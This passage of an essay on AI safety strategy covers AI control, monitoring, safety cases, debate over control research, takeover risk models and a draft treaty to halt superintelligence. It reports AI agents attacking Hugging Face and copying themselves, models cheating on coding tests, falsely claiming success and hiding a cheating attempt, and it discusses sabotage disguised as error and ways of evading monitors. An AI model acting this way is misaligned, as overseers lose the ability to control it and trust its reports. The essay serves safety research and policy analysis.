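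The replay was an easy test, though, because OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like and the July agents made little effort to hide from people. It also shows that the system would have raised an alarm, but not that anyone would have responded correctly.

For emergencies, OpenAI has built a central control that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. It works through the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research team does not have to build its own off switch. But it cannot undo what an agent has already done on someone else's computer. In July, giving the order an hour after the first sign of trouble would have been soon enough, but that might be too late for agents that could copy themselves elsewhere within minutes.

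### Records of what happens inside

OpenAI could replay the July attack only because it had kept records. Its new guidelines recommend storing unalterable transcripts of what agents do, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This protects investigations from agents trying to hide what they did and from staff who edit records by accident. Records of internal use would also show a company how many agents are running, who started them and what they can access. Without that information, it would struggle to recognise a rogue deployment.

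Rules have covered AI products more than companies' internal use of AI. In the February 2025 conversation with Shlegeris, Kolter said that discussion of AI governance was mostly about released systems, and he didn't expect unreleased ones to become the main concern in the near future. Seventeen months later, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under Californian and EU law, still applies to internal use in only "some cases", where the risk comes from models getting around oversight.

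In September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for the law to go further by requiring developers to monitor for misaligned behaviour and show that their safeguards work (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). Developers would also have to notify an organisation promptly if a model broke into its systems during development and accessed its confidential information. OpenAI is also developing its own system for reporting serious incidents and monitoring internal use. A company that writes its own reporting rules can make them convenient for itself, but OpenAI's experience could help legislators decide what to require.

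### Outside assessors

METR designed its Frontier Risk Report to assess whole companies and their internal use of AI. It wants such assessments to happen periodically, regardless of what the companies release. Under their agreements with METR, the companies could not veto the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

A reader of METR's summary objected that the assessor needs the relationship more than the company does. This is a fair criticism of any voluntary scheme, because a company that dislikes the questions can decline to take part next time. Lehane supports compulsory independent assessment under federal law. In the meantime, he has endorsed two California bills, one to designate qualified assessors and another to set rules on the independence of AI auditors. Compulsory assessment would make it harder for companies to opt out, but assessors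 would still depend on the companies to explain systems that few outsiders understand.

### Safety cases before training continues

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case requires a company to show that the risk is acceptable before it continues, whereas ordinary testing lets the company continue unless a test finds a problem. Industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases.

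On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed applying this approach to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before any frontier run of this kind continues. The documentation might argue that the model cannot reach the outside world, that monitors would detect it if it did, and that staff could stop it in time, and it would need to give evidence for each claim.

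As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines also require someone other than the safety case's author to look for holes in it and write a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company should have a plan ready to pause every run that relies on a safety case if staff discover a new weakness that undermines it. Auditors should get enough access to check the evidence, and the company should publish its findings after serious incidents.

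A single veto is a strong formal power, but it may be weaker in practice because everyone who holds it works for the company, which loses time and money when a run stops. The dissenting report may help, because a leader who approves a run over a written objection will find it harder to claim ignorance afterwards.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says the complexity that emerges with each new level of AI capability will make it hard to match the rigour of safety cases for aviation or nuclear power. Scheming adds a problem that aircraft don't have, because a model may behave more safely when it recognises that it is being tested. The guidelines therefore ask developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set a level of recognition that would block a run.

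The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by the public. This is a serious gap if, as the human-level argument holds, the danger comes from using the models. OpenAI's November post narrows the gap by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

### Karnofsky's four priorities

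In 2023, Karnofsky listed four priorities: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI company, and information security. Containing misaligned systems would fit under several of these, but his list is much broader than control.

He values attempts to find a fundamental solution to alignment, but he also wants practical work, such as making sure that training doesn't reward bad behaviour. If someone tells an AI system to make money and then praises it for profits it secretly stole, the training has encouraged theft. He thought the greatest need for more effort was in testing methods on deliberately created threats, which he calls threat assessment. Researchers would create, for example, a deceptive AI system too weak to do harm, then test whether their methods detect and correct the deception. He compares this to giving mice cancer to learn how to cure it.

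He uses "standards" to mean tests for dangerous AI, backed by a rule that nobody may train or release a system that fails them. If an existing model showed early signs of danger, its developer would not train a bigger one. He expects good tests to create a large commercial incentive for safety, because companies would have to pass them to sell anything. That depends on the tests being hard for unsafe systems to pass, which is the same difficulty that safety cases face.

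Karnofsky thinks a careful company at the frontier could pay for safety research, influence regulation and use its first powerful systems to make later ones safer. He reminds listeners that he is married to the president of Anthropic. He doesn't recommend that people rush to start AI companies. A company that cared mainly about winning could leave everyone else with less time. He also argues that making a company's models harder to steal is worth a lot, even if theft remains possible.

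These priorities reflect a more hopeful scenario than one in which AI defeats humanity. Karnofsky thinks ordinary training might produce human-level systems that are safe for the moment, either because they do what people want or because they are too weak to gain by rebelling. Developers could then set huge numbers of them to work on alignment. He imagines them doing the equivalent of thousands of years of human research in a few months. If each worked at the pace of one person, 20,000 copies could do this in three months. Control would protect people during this work, but alignment would have to succeed before the systems became too capable to contain.

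### The capability ceiling

Control works only while overseers can distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. An engineer who can't understand a proposed change to a power grid can't tell whether it hides something harmful, and a weaker AI reviewer may do no better. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found monitoring more difficult as its models become more capable.

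On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could loosen as safeguards improved and human capabilities grew. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports their warning that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. Under their proposal, each developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going beyond an agreed level, and would first be tested on whether it could reliably monitor its models.

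Finding that level will be difficult. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much harder to oversee with little change in its perplexity. The level may also differ between skills. A system that was superhuman only at hacking might escape from its sandbox even though people could still understand its plans.

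Better AI reviewers could make it possible to monitor more capable systems, and AI companies will try to build them. But a reviewer able to understand a very capable system would itself be very capable, and people would need a reason to trust it.

### Sabotage that looks like error

Some harmful actions are hard to detect even when the AI system is no more capable than the people checking its work. No honest agent should steal data, but a poor experiment could be either sabotage or a mistake. In his conversation with Kolter, Shlegeris said that loss of control is particularly difficult to study because models might sabotage the research and people might have to get it right the first time.

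Suppose 10% of an honest agent's experiments contain a serious error, and a saboteur raises its own rate to 15%. If reviewers catch every serious error in 100 experiments from each, they should expect about ten from the honest agent and fifteen from the saboteur. But an honest agent would make fifteen or more errors about 7% of the time, so a company with hundreds of honest agents would wrongly suspect dozens of them. Reviewers could also look for patterns in the errors, such as whether they always make a model seem safer. This would require them to understand the research well, and checking it properly might take as long as doing it.

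Safety research is especially vulnerable to this. Kolter said that people still use "vibes" to judge how much a piece of research reduces catastrophic risk, so they might not notice if the research stopped helping. Control could keep the agents from escaping and still leave their developers falsely believing that the next model was aligned. Karnofsky's hopeful story shares this weakness, because the thousands of years of alignment research would come from systems that nobody yet had good reason to trust.

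### Other companies and open models

One company's safeguards protect people only from that company's models. Its competitors may have weaker monitoring. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can switch it off once people are running it on their own computers. Lehane expects open models to keep getting closer to today's frontier. He doesn't want safety rules for frontier companies to become restrictions on open models in general, because most open models compete on cost and control instead of capability. That may be reasonable now, but it doesn't settle what should happen when a freely available model is capable enough to join a takeover.

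Karnofsky recognises that making some AI systems safe isn't enough, because people also need a way to stop the dangerous ones. He hopes that safe systems would greatly outnumber dangerous ones and help to detect them, much as law-abiding people keep criminals in check today. If AI systems could take over by force of numbers, a larger number of safe systems should help to prevent it. But a rogue group may need to find only one weakness among all the things that defenders have to protect. This defence also depends on the supposedly safe systems actually being safe, which the careful companies would have to establish first.

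Standards could spread the burden more evenly. When Wiblin asked what would happen if a less worried company refused to take part, Karnofsky suggested letting a cautious developer go ahead with a dangerous system if it could show that someone else was about to build one. Wiblin objected that the most reckless company could then lead all the others into danger. Karnofsky agreed that this was a real concern but didn't think everyone had to sign up from the start, because peer pressure and regulation could bring in others later. Even a few years of common standards, he argued, would change what the leading companies worked on.

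### If AI climbs fast

An intelligence explosion would shorten the useful life of almost everything in this programme. Suppose control methods work until AI systems are two years of progress, at the current pace, beyond today's. If progress became ten times faster, those methods would last about ten weeks, which is hardly long enough to investigate one serious incident and change how a company trains its models.

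Procedures would also fall further behind. In August, OpenAI was still rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets its safety thresholds. Most of the framework dated from 2023, and the company's models were already approaching or reaching the critical thresholds it described, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Information security would keep much of its value as long as it could stop thieves from starting a second intelligence explosion elsewhere. Safety cases might too, because a company that took them seriously would have to stop training once it could no longer explain how it would monitor the next model. But that would protect people from a rapid increase in AI capabilities only if the company did stop and its rivals had to stop as well.

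## Whether controlling early systems addresses most of the risk

If every AI company adopted strong control measures and they worked, people would be safe from the first AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe. But those systems would then help build much more capable ones, and few people expect control to work on those for long. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the later systems account for most of the danger, and that control research therefore does little to reduce it.

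### Plausible but wrong

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Wentworth divides the future into two stages. First, companies have roughly human-level AI that can transform research. Later, they have superintelligence, which he expects to kill people or permanently disempower them unless someone has already solved some hard alignment problems. He finds 2–20% a sensible range for the chance that an early system schemes successfully, but he thinks the later stage carries far more of the total risk.

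On this view, early systems matter mainly as helpers in aligning superintelligence. In the catastrophe Wentworth considers typical, a company asks its AI to solve that problem and gets "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. His example is AI-generated pictures of baby peacocks with fanned-out tails. Real chicks look nothing like that, but someone who has never seen one can't tell. Nobody can safely check an alignment plan against a real superintelligence, so the company believes the plan, lets its AI improve itself, and finds out too late that the plan was wrong.

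This can happen without any AI system scheming. An AI might flatter the alignment team with clever arguments that their favourite ideas will work. If the team asks it to criticise its own proposal, it may give reassuring arguments with subtle flaws, because satisfying a few particular researchers is easier than solving the problem. The plan could still fail even if the team examined the AI and correctly concluded that it wasn't scheming.

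This critique matters only to people who expect superintelligence. Someone who accepts the human-level argument and thinks AI will stop near human ability does not expect a second stage, so the critique gives them no reason to neglect control.

### The replies

Buck Shlegeris commented below the essay that Wentworth had described the main limitations of control reasonably well. But he found the essay very unconvincing as a reason to give control less than about 20% of all AI safety research effort. He thought preventing early schemers from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale was a robust way to reduce risk. He admitted that he hadn't justified a precise figure, which would involve forecasting, for example, whether escaped AI systems would push developers into building a superintelligence they couldn't control. He also thought control would reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent"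 systems, which would make the boundary between the two stages less sharp.

Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found the point they disagreed about but had not debated it. Wentworth expects scheming by early systems to be unlikely, or easier to fix than other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

Elsewhere in the discussion, Wentworth suggested several ways he might turn out to be right. For example, early AI systems might not fully cooperate with each other, or just reading their written reasoning might be enough to catch them. The evidence since then is mixed. The Hugging Face agents cooperated readily, though nearly all were copies of one model. But they did little to hide from people, and METR's exercise at Anthropic suggests that reading AI systems' reasoning may help a lot in catching them, as long as they reason in text that people can follow.

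Shlegeris is also fairly optimistic about catching lies, because an AI system that lies about a calculation would have trouble inventing the same wrong answer, with a consistent explanation, each time someone rephrased the question. Wentworth replied that the system could give the same wrong answer every time by choosing a natural-looking mistake or something that most experts wrongly believe. An honest system trained to please its judges might do the same, so he doubts that it makes much difference whether the system is lying.

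At least one leading control researcher has moved towards Wentworth's position on what is likely to go wrong. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Greenblatt predicts that sloppy work made to look good will be the main problem around the time AI fully automates AI research. He describes this worry as pretty similar to Wentworth's, though he is more hopeful that some people at AI companies will notice and that fixes exist. He would worry more about scheming if AI stopped reasoning in readable text, and he expects to worry about it a great deal once AI is far more capable than full automation requires. Scheming could therefore become a serious problem around the time control stops working.

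### A model with two phases

One commenter liked Wentworth's two stages but wanted numbers. Let p1 be the chance of an AI takeover in the first phase, and p2 the chance of one in the second phase if people get through the first. Then:

chance of avoiding takeover = (1 − p1) × (1 − p2)

The commenter set p1 at 10% and p2 at 99%, so the overall chance of getting safely through both phases is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. The commenter assumed that a billion dollars would roughly double the odds of getting safely through whichever phase it was spent on. Spending it on control would cut p1 to about 5% and raise the overall chance to 0.95%. Spending it on aligning superintelligence would cut p2 to about 98% and raise the overall chance to 1.8%, a gain 18 times as large.

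The commenter concluded that control and alignment both deserve billions of dollars, which is reasonable if money is plentiful. If a takeover would kill everyone, even the 0.05 percentage points from control would save 4 million lives in expectation, in a world of 8 billion people. But a funder who can afford only one should choose alignment.

If the chance of getting through a phase is s, the odds are s/(1 − s). Doubling the odds raises the chance to 2s/(1 + s), which multiplies the overall chance of avoiding takeover by 2/(1 + s). This factor is close to 2 when s is tiny and falls towards 1 as s approaches 1, so equal effort does more in whichever phase is riskier. On the commenter's numbers, alignment remains the better choice for ten doublings in a row, because it takes that many to bring p2 below 10%.

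A p2 of 99% is very pessimistic. Someone could think superintelligence has a 90% chance of taking over if anyone builds it, but only a one-in-three chance of being built, which makes p2 30%. Doubling the odds of avoiding takeover in the second phase then cuts p2 to about 18%.

| Risk in the second phase (p2) | Chance of avoiding takeover | After spending on control | After spending on alignment |
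|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 63% | 66.5% | 74% |

Alignment still raises the chance more, since even perfect control, which would cut p1 to zero, would raise it only to 70%. But the funder should now turn to control much sooner, because two doublings bring p2 just below 10%.

### What would put control first

The simplest way to reverse the ranking is to assume a riskier first phase. With p1 at 50% and p2 at 30%, the chance of avoiding takeover is 35%. Spending on control raises it to about 47%, and spending on alignment to about 41%. Someone who finds the human-level argument convincing and doubts that superintelligence is coming soon might well make estimates like these.

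Control might also take fewer resources. Redwood Research thinks companies can control early systems without a fundamental breakthrough, whereas Wentworth thinks nobody has any idea how to solve the alignment problems of superintelligence. With p1 back at 10% and p2 at 30%, doubling the odds in the first phase should come first if it takes no more than about a third of the resources needed to double them in the second, which seems plausible. With p2 at 99%, it would have to take no more than about a thirteenth, which is harder to believe but not absurd if alignment research is as stuck as Wentworth thinks.

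The model also treats the two phases as separate, but success in the first could make the second safer. With p2 at 30%, control would do as much good as alignment if it cut p1 to 5% and p2 to 22%. About two-thirds of its benefit would then come from the second phase. Many people hope control will help in this way, with companies keeping their early AI systems from causing a disaster while those systems work out how to align their successors.

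Success in the first phase could instead make the second more dangerous. A commenter on Wentworth's essay worried that if control prevents minor disasters, people may not become alarmed until they face AI that control can't stop. If p2 rose from 30% to 34% as a result, the benefit of control would disappear. *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025) raised the same worry. One reply argued that looking for bad behaviour makes people more likely to find evidence of misalignment, and that it would be surprising if they did better by not looking, letting AI systems escape or gain influence, and hoping for a bigger reaction.

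The respondent is probably right that nobody should invite a disaster for the publicity it would bring. But OpenAI responded to the warnings that came before July by fixing software, and it paused training only after outsiders had been harmed. Evidence that a company keeps to itself may change very little, so control is more likely to make the second phase safer if companies have to report what they catch.

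### Getting safety research out of untrusted systems

In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, Greenblatt distinguished two problems. A company might need to get useful work from AI that is trying to sabotage it, or from AI that isn't scheming but whose work is hard to check. Shlegeris counts only the first as part of control, although he wants people to work on both. Control could therefore achieve everything its advocates intend it to without addressing Wentworth's main worry.

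Even the first kind of work might not help if companies used the same methods to speed up capabilities research. Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress with Kokotajlo, suggested that control should help safety research more, because a schemer has more reason to hold back on it. Lucius Bushnaq doubted this, because a future superintelligence might wipe out earlier AI systems as readily as it would people, which could give a schemer reason to slow capabilities research too. Shlegeris accepted that the objection might be right, but pointed out that it applies to anything that gives AI developers more options.

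Capabilities research has an advantage in any case. Greenblatt told the Dwarkesh Podcast that it is "pretty verifiable" and that AI systems can improve at it step by step against various measures. Some safety research can be checked and improved in the same way. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents tried to rid models of faults such as deception, flattery and obeying users who trick them into ignoring their rules, with success measured on public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea.

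This is good evidence that AI can already do useful safety work when a test can score it. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they could keep improving their methods against the benchmarks while the humans submitted ideas without revising them. More importantly, nobody has a benchmark for whether a superintelligence is aligned. A method that lowers a model's score on a deception test might make the model honest, or might only change its answers to questions like those in the test.

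### Research that nobody can mark

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute develop a version of Wentworth's worry in much more detail in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They assume that the AI systems doing the research are not scheming. In their scenario, each generation of AI works with human researchers to gather evidence on whether the next is safe. They use this evidence to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company puts the next generation to work, and that generation helps to assess the one after.

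This plan relies on judgements that have no clear test and that people are systematically unreliable at making. Researchers can't test a dangerous AI system by giving it a real chance to do serious harm, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models made to misbehave, and then decide how far the results apply to the real system. Mistakes in that decision can go unnoticed even if every experiment is sound.

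Combining the evidence is also difficult. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest the next model is safe but share one assumption about how AI systems behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose reviewers start at 50% that the model is scheming, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. If there is still a 20% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, making all ten papers uninformative, the probability is about 10%. Reviewers who treated the papers as independent would therefore underestimate the danger a hundredfold, even if they assessed each paper correctly.

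Human researchers make errors like this too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Copies of one model share blind spots, so agreement among a thousand of them may be only weak evidence that they are right. AI researchers can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving the file for a scheming test a name that reveals its purpose to the model taking it.

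Current models already show some of the problem. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests of their models on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Greenblatt saw similar behaviour in Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Once, when he had a model merge several attempts at a task, it didn't mention that one attempt had scored well by blatantly cheating, though it told him immediately when he asked. Having a second copy of the model review the work helped, but the reviewer sometimes believed write-ups that made it seem the first copy had done work it hadn't.

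Greenblatt was using the models near the limits of their ability on work that is unusually hard to check, so most users would see less of the behaviour he described. He thought it about 70% likely that this specific behaviour would be much rarer within a year, but very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking an answer is about as hard as producing it. Much of the research needed to align superintelligence consists of such tasks.

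### Whether mistakes can be corrected

A reader of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argued that alignment is easier than people expect because developers can fail many times and still recover, as engineers learn from a bridge that falls. Scientists have also often believed wrong theories for decades, and later experiments usually corrected them. If developers can keep recovering from their failures, p2 could be far below 99%. The essay, by a researcher at Anthropic, argues that the hardest part of the problem hasn't arrived yet, because people can still understand what current models are doing by reviewing it directly.

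Engineers can learn from failures they can see. The optimistic view is therefore persuasive for models whose failures are visible and limited, which includes every model so far. It is less persuasive for a safety assessment whose first visible error might be a takeover. Errors can also build up over a series of handovers. If each assessment independently had a 95% chance of being right, ten would all be right only about 60% of the time.

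Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways forward. Developers could train AI on research tasks that people can mark and hope the skill carries over to tasks they can't, or break a hard judgement into parts that people can check. But nobody can confirm that a skill has carried over without some way to mark the harder task, and existing methods for dividing up judgements don't account for evidence that shares assumptions. Researchers can still start testing such methods now. One team could have an AI system hide errors in a collection of papers, while another tries to find them with AI help. Or AI could attempt research problems that people solved after its training data ends, so the testers know the answers.

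Some people think reducing slop should be a priority separate from control. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, one participant argues that slop-free AI would help everybody make fewer mistakes. Another replies that this just describes more powerful AI, as long as it is aligned. Avoiding slop and increasing capabilities do overlap, because a system that reasons more carefully about safety would probably reason more carefully about capabilities too. Better ways for people to check safety claims would do less to speed up the capabilities research that creates the danger.

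Control advocates may not need their early systems to align a superintelligence directly. One commenter on Wentworth's essay proposed the smaller goal of building AI that people can trust and that is capable enough to take over all human work on safety, without being superintelligent. People would then have to make fewer assessments themselves. But they would still have to judge whether the AI deserved that trust, and Greenblatt considers making the handover go well an open-ended task that is hard to check.

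### A longer gap between the phases

Most of these plans need time, and a pause would provide it by lengthening the interval between the two phases. During the pause, companies would still be running early AI systems they couldn't fully trust. If those systems carry a risk h of takeover in each extra year, a pause of T years changes the model to:

chance of avoiding takeover = (1 − p1) × (1 − h)^T × (1 − p2)

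Here p2 should fall as T grows, if the research is good. If p1 is 10%, p2 starts at 30%, h is 2%, and every five years of research doubles the odds of surviving superintelligence, a five-year pause raises the chance of avoiding takeover from 63% to about 67%. If the research is slop and p2 stays at 30%, the same pause lowers the chance to about 57%.

Better control makes a pause more valuable. If it halves the yearly risk to 1%, a five-year pause raises the chance to about 70% and a ten-year pause to about 74%. Without that improvement, a ten-year pause gives a slightly lower chance than a five-year one, because the risk from the early systems builds up faster than the research reduces p2.

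When a reader asked control advocates to say openly that their strategy also needed a pause, Shlegeris pointed out that Redwood Research already recommends some restraint. It wants companies to hold off on building wildly superintelligent AI for as long as weaker systems can solve the critical problems. How long companies could hold off depends partly on whether people can tell when those systems have solved the problems.

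## Arguments that fit neither kind

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, however slowly it arrived. Their argument depends on superintelligence but not on an intelligence explosion, so it is neither a human-level argument nor a fast-climb argument.

Conversely, AI could arrive suddenly but never go far beyond human level. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. They expect this even if AI doesn't speed up its own improvement and companies stop adding computing power.

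Separating how capable the AI must be from how quickly it must arrive gives four cells, each with its own priority.

| | The AI must arrive quickly | The AI can arrive at any speed |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI must be superhuman** | The fast-climb argument, as in *AI 2027*. Priority: slow and govern automated AI research | Yudkowsky and Soares. Priority: halt before superintelligence |
| **Human-level AI is enough** | No complete published argument, though MacAskill and Moorhouse supply part of one. Priority: slow the rollout and give defenders a head start | Karnofsky; Christiano's *What failure looks like*. Priority: monitor, limit and contain AI systems |

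### Superintelligence at any speed

Yudkowsky and Soares note that developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, rather than by writing goals into it. Many different goals could lead to the same good behaviour. A model whose goals differ from the intended ones may keep behaving well as long as people can correct it. Once it can defeat them, it no longer has a reason to behave well, and nobody can retrain it. Developers therefore have to succeed the first time they build a system that could defeat people, after testing only systems that couldn't. Slower progress gives them more tests, but still only on the weaker systems.

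Slow progress could also lead to a large gap in ability. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the book's website, points out that human brains grew gradually to three or four times the size of chimpanzees' brains, yet humans became enormously more capable. So AI could plausibly cross an important threshold without any sudden change in how companies build it. But the comparison can't show how close the threshold is, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody knows.

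Clara Collier, who reviewed the book, doubts that the argument works without a sudden change. In a passage quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, she says that having a single chance matters so much only if today's AI is so unlike superintelligence that "any work we do now is irrelevant". In a comment on *contra collier on iabied*, she withdrew the claim that the book relies on foom (slang for explosive self-improvement). She still thinks its story needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AI with general human-level ability and the systems before it.

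Collier's objection is persuasive for mistakes that show up in weaker models, because developers who improve AI in small steps can correct those as they go. It is less persuasive for scheming. A model that behaves well only because it can't win yet would pass every test until it could win, however many small steps developers took. Small steps would help only if people could examine the model's goals more directly, for example by reading its reasoning. So the case that speed doesn't matter depends heavily on how likely scheming is.

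Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, expect that AI might speed up its own development. A participant in the discussion *Why are we worried about ASI* points out that the institute's account of the danger includes an intelligence explosion. But their argument leads to the same conclusion without the explosion, with superintelligence arriving later.

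For anyone who accepts this argument, a speed limit postpones the disaster, and prevents it only if the extra time is enough to solve alignment. If superintelligence is five years away at the current pace, halving the pace adds five years. Researchers at MIRI want to be able to wait for decades, so they would halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. Plan A comes close to this, because it stops short of superintelligence while researchers work on alignment.

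### A draft treaty for a halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the institute, sets out such a halt. Member countries would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to stop anyone under their jurisdiction from doing so. The US and China would lead the agreement, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues think that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the US stopped alone, and that someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years if only the US and China stopped.

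Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
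| Further training of existing models, above 10^23 | Banned |

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24. People could keep using those models but could not train new ones on that scale.

To enforce these limits, governments would track chips. Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored building. A developer who stayed within that limit by using 16 H100s could train a small model with 10^22 operations in about a week, but would need two years to train a banned one with 10^24.

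Inspectors could monitor the declared sites with cameras, power measurements and reruns of sample work. They could also restrict the connections between chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one, so slow cables would let a company run its existing models for customers but not train a large new one. If inspectors couldn't verify what a site was doing, the site would have to switch off its chips.

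The draft also bans or monitors research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues say banning research is normally a bad idea, but they think a limit on computing power would fail without such a ban. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in a week without permission. The same drop would take two years if efficiency improved tenfold a year, which IFP thinks is possible.

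If a country broke the rules, or tried to build superintelligence outside the agreement, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out limited cyber or military attacks on the project. A member could withdraw with a year's notice, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the others could use that year to make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

### Where the treaty could fail

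Scher and colleagues admit that a small secret project would be hard to find. Intelligence agencies would probably notice thousands of researchers and a huge data centre, but might miss a few people exploring a new kind of AI on ordinary computers. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that the danger comes from this kind of small project. It predicts that some future approach, unlike today's language models, will need at most about 30 person-years of research, or three years' work for ten people, to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent. The essay acknowledges that this view is unusual, and language models have needed far more work. But if it is right, AI could become superintelligent without first automating AI research, so limits on automated research wouldn't stop it.

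The draft's second weakness has become more serious since publication. Checking how people use existing models is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one. Scher and colleagues thought this was manageable because, in August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. METR's findings at Anthropic make that harder to believe. A halt today would probably have to control some uses of existing models as well as the training of new ones, and Scher and colleagues expected controls on use to be more invasive.

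The chips would also still exist. If governments dismantled them and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft instead lets people keep using chips for permitted work, which preserves much of the benefit of AI but leaves less time to stop a country that cheats. This problem is a milder version of Forethought's objection to Plan A, since the draft also lets governments cap chip production.

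A surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the agreement of both the US and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries would keep using their own spies and satellites, but suspicion alone might not justify sanctions, let alone an attack.

Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is worried enough to sign such an agreement, and propose smaller steps first. In MIRI's version, the two countries would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then tell each other about major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The thresholds are guesses. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, warns that its authors are neither policymakers nor experts in international law.

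Someone who isn't convinced that a halt is necessary could still support preparing for one. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher call the laws, institutions and technology needed for a halt an "Off Switch". Building one is easier to defend than halting immediately, but waiting to use it is risky if the models that make a halt seem urgent can also do the research the halt is meant to prevent.

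### Human-level AI that arrives suddenly

An AI that arrives suddenly can defeat defenders even if it is no cleverer than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model can find 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software, each of which a human specialist could have found, and that the maintainers can repair 500 a week. If a million copies start searching on the first day, they could find all the flaws almost at once, and some would stay open for 20 weeks. If the same search were spread over two years, the copies would find about 100 flaws a week and the maintainers could keep up.

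Scher and colleagues expect a period when AI can attack critical infrastructure but hasn't yet helped secure all of it. Fist and Khan of IFP worry more about biology. They report that AI can already design working virus genomes, and they think people may be unable to produce and distribute defences against an engineered virus in time. Faster AI progress would give defenders even less time.

To turn a successful attack into a takeover, misaligned copies would still have to use those 20 weeks to gain something that lasted after the repairs, such as hidden control over computers that people couldn't do without. Karnofsky's argument comes closest to explaining how they could, but it doesn't rely on a short period of weakness. Nobody seems to have worked out a full argument for takeover that does.

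The most useful response is to slow the rollout. A company could let software maintainers use the model for 20 weeks before anyone else, then add copies gradually. A speed limit on AI capabilities would do less, because it doesn't limit the number of copies. But the head start wouldn't help against agents already misbehaving inside the company. Internal monitoring would matter most in the first weeks, when staff have the least experience with the model.

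### Arguments that may need a climb after all

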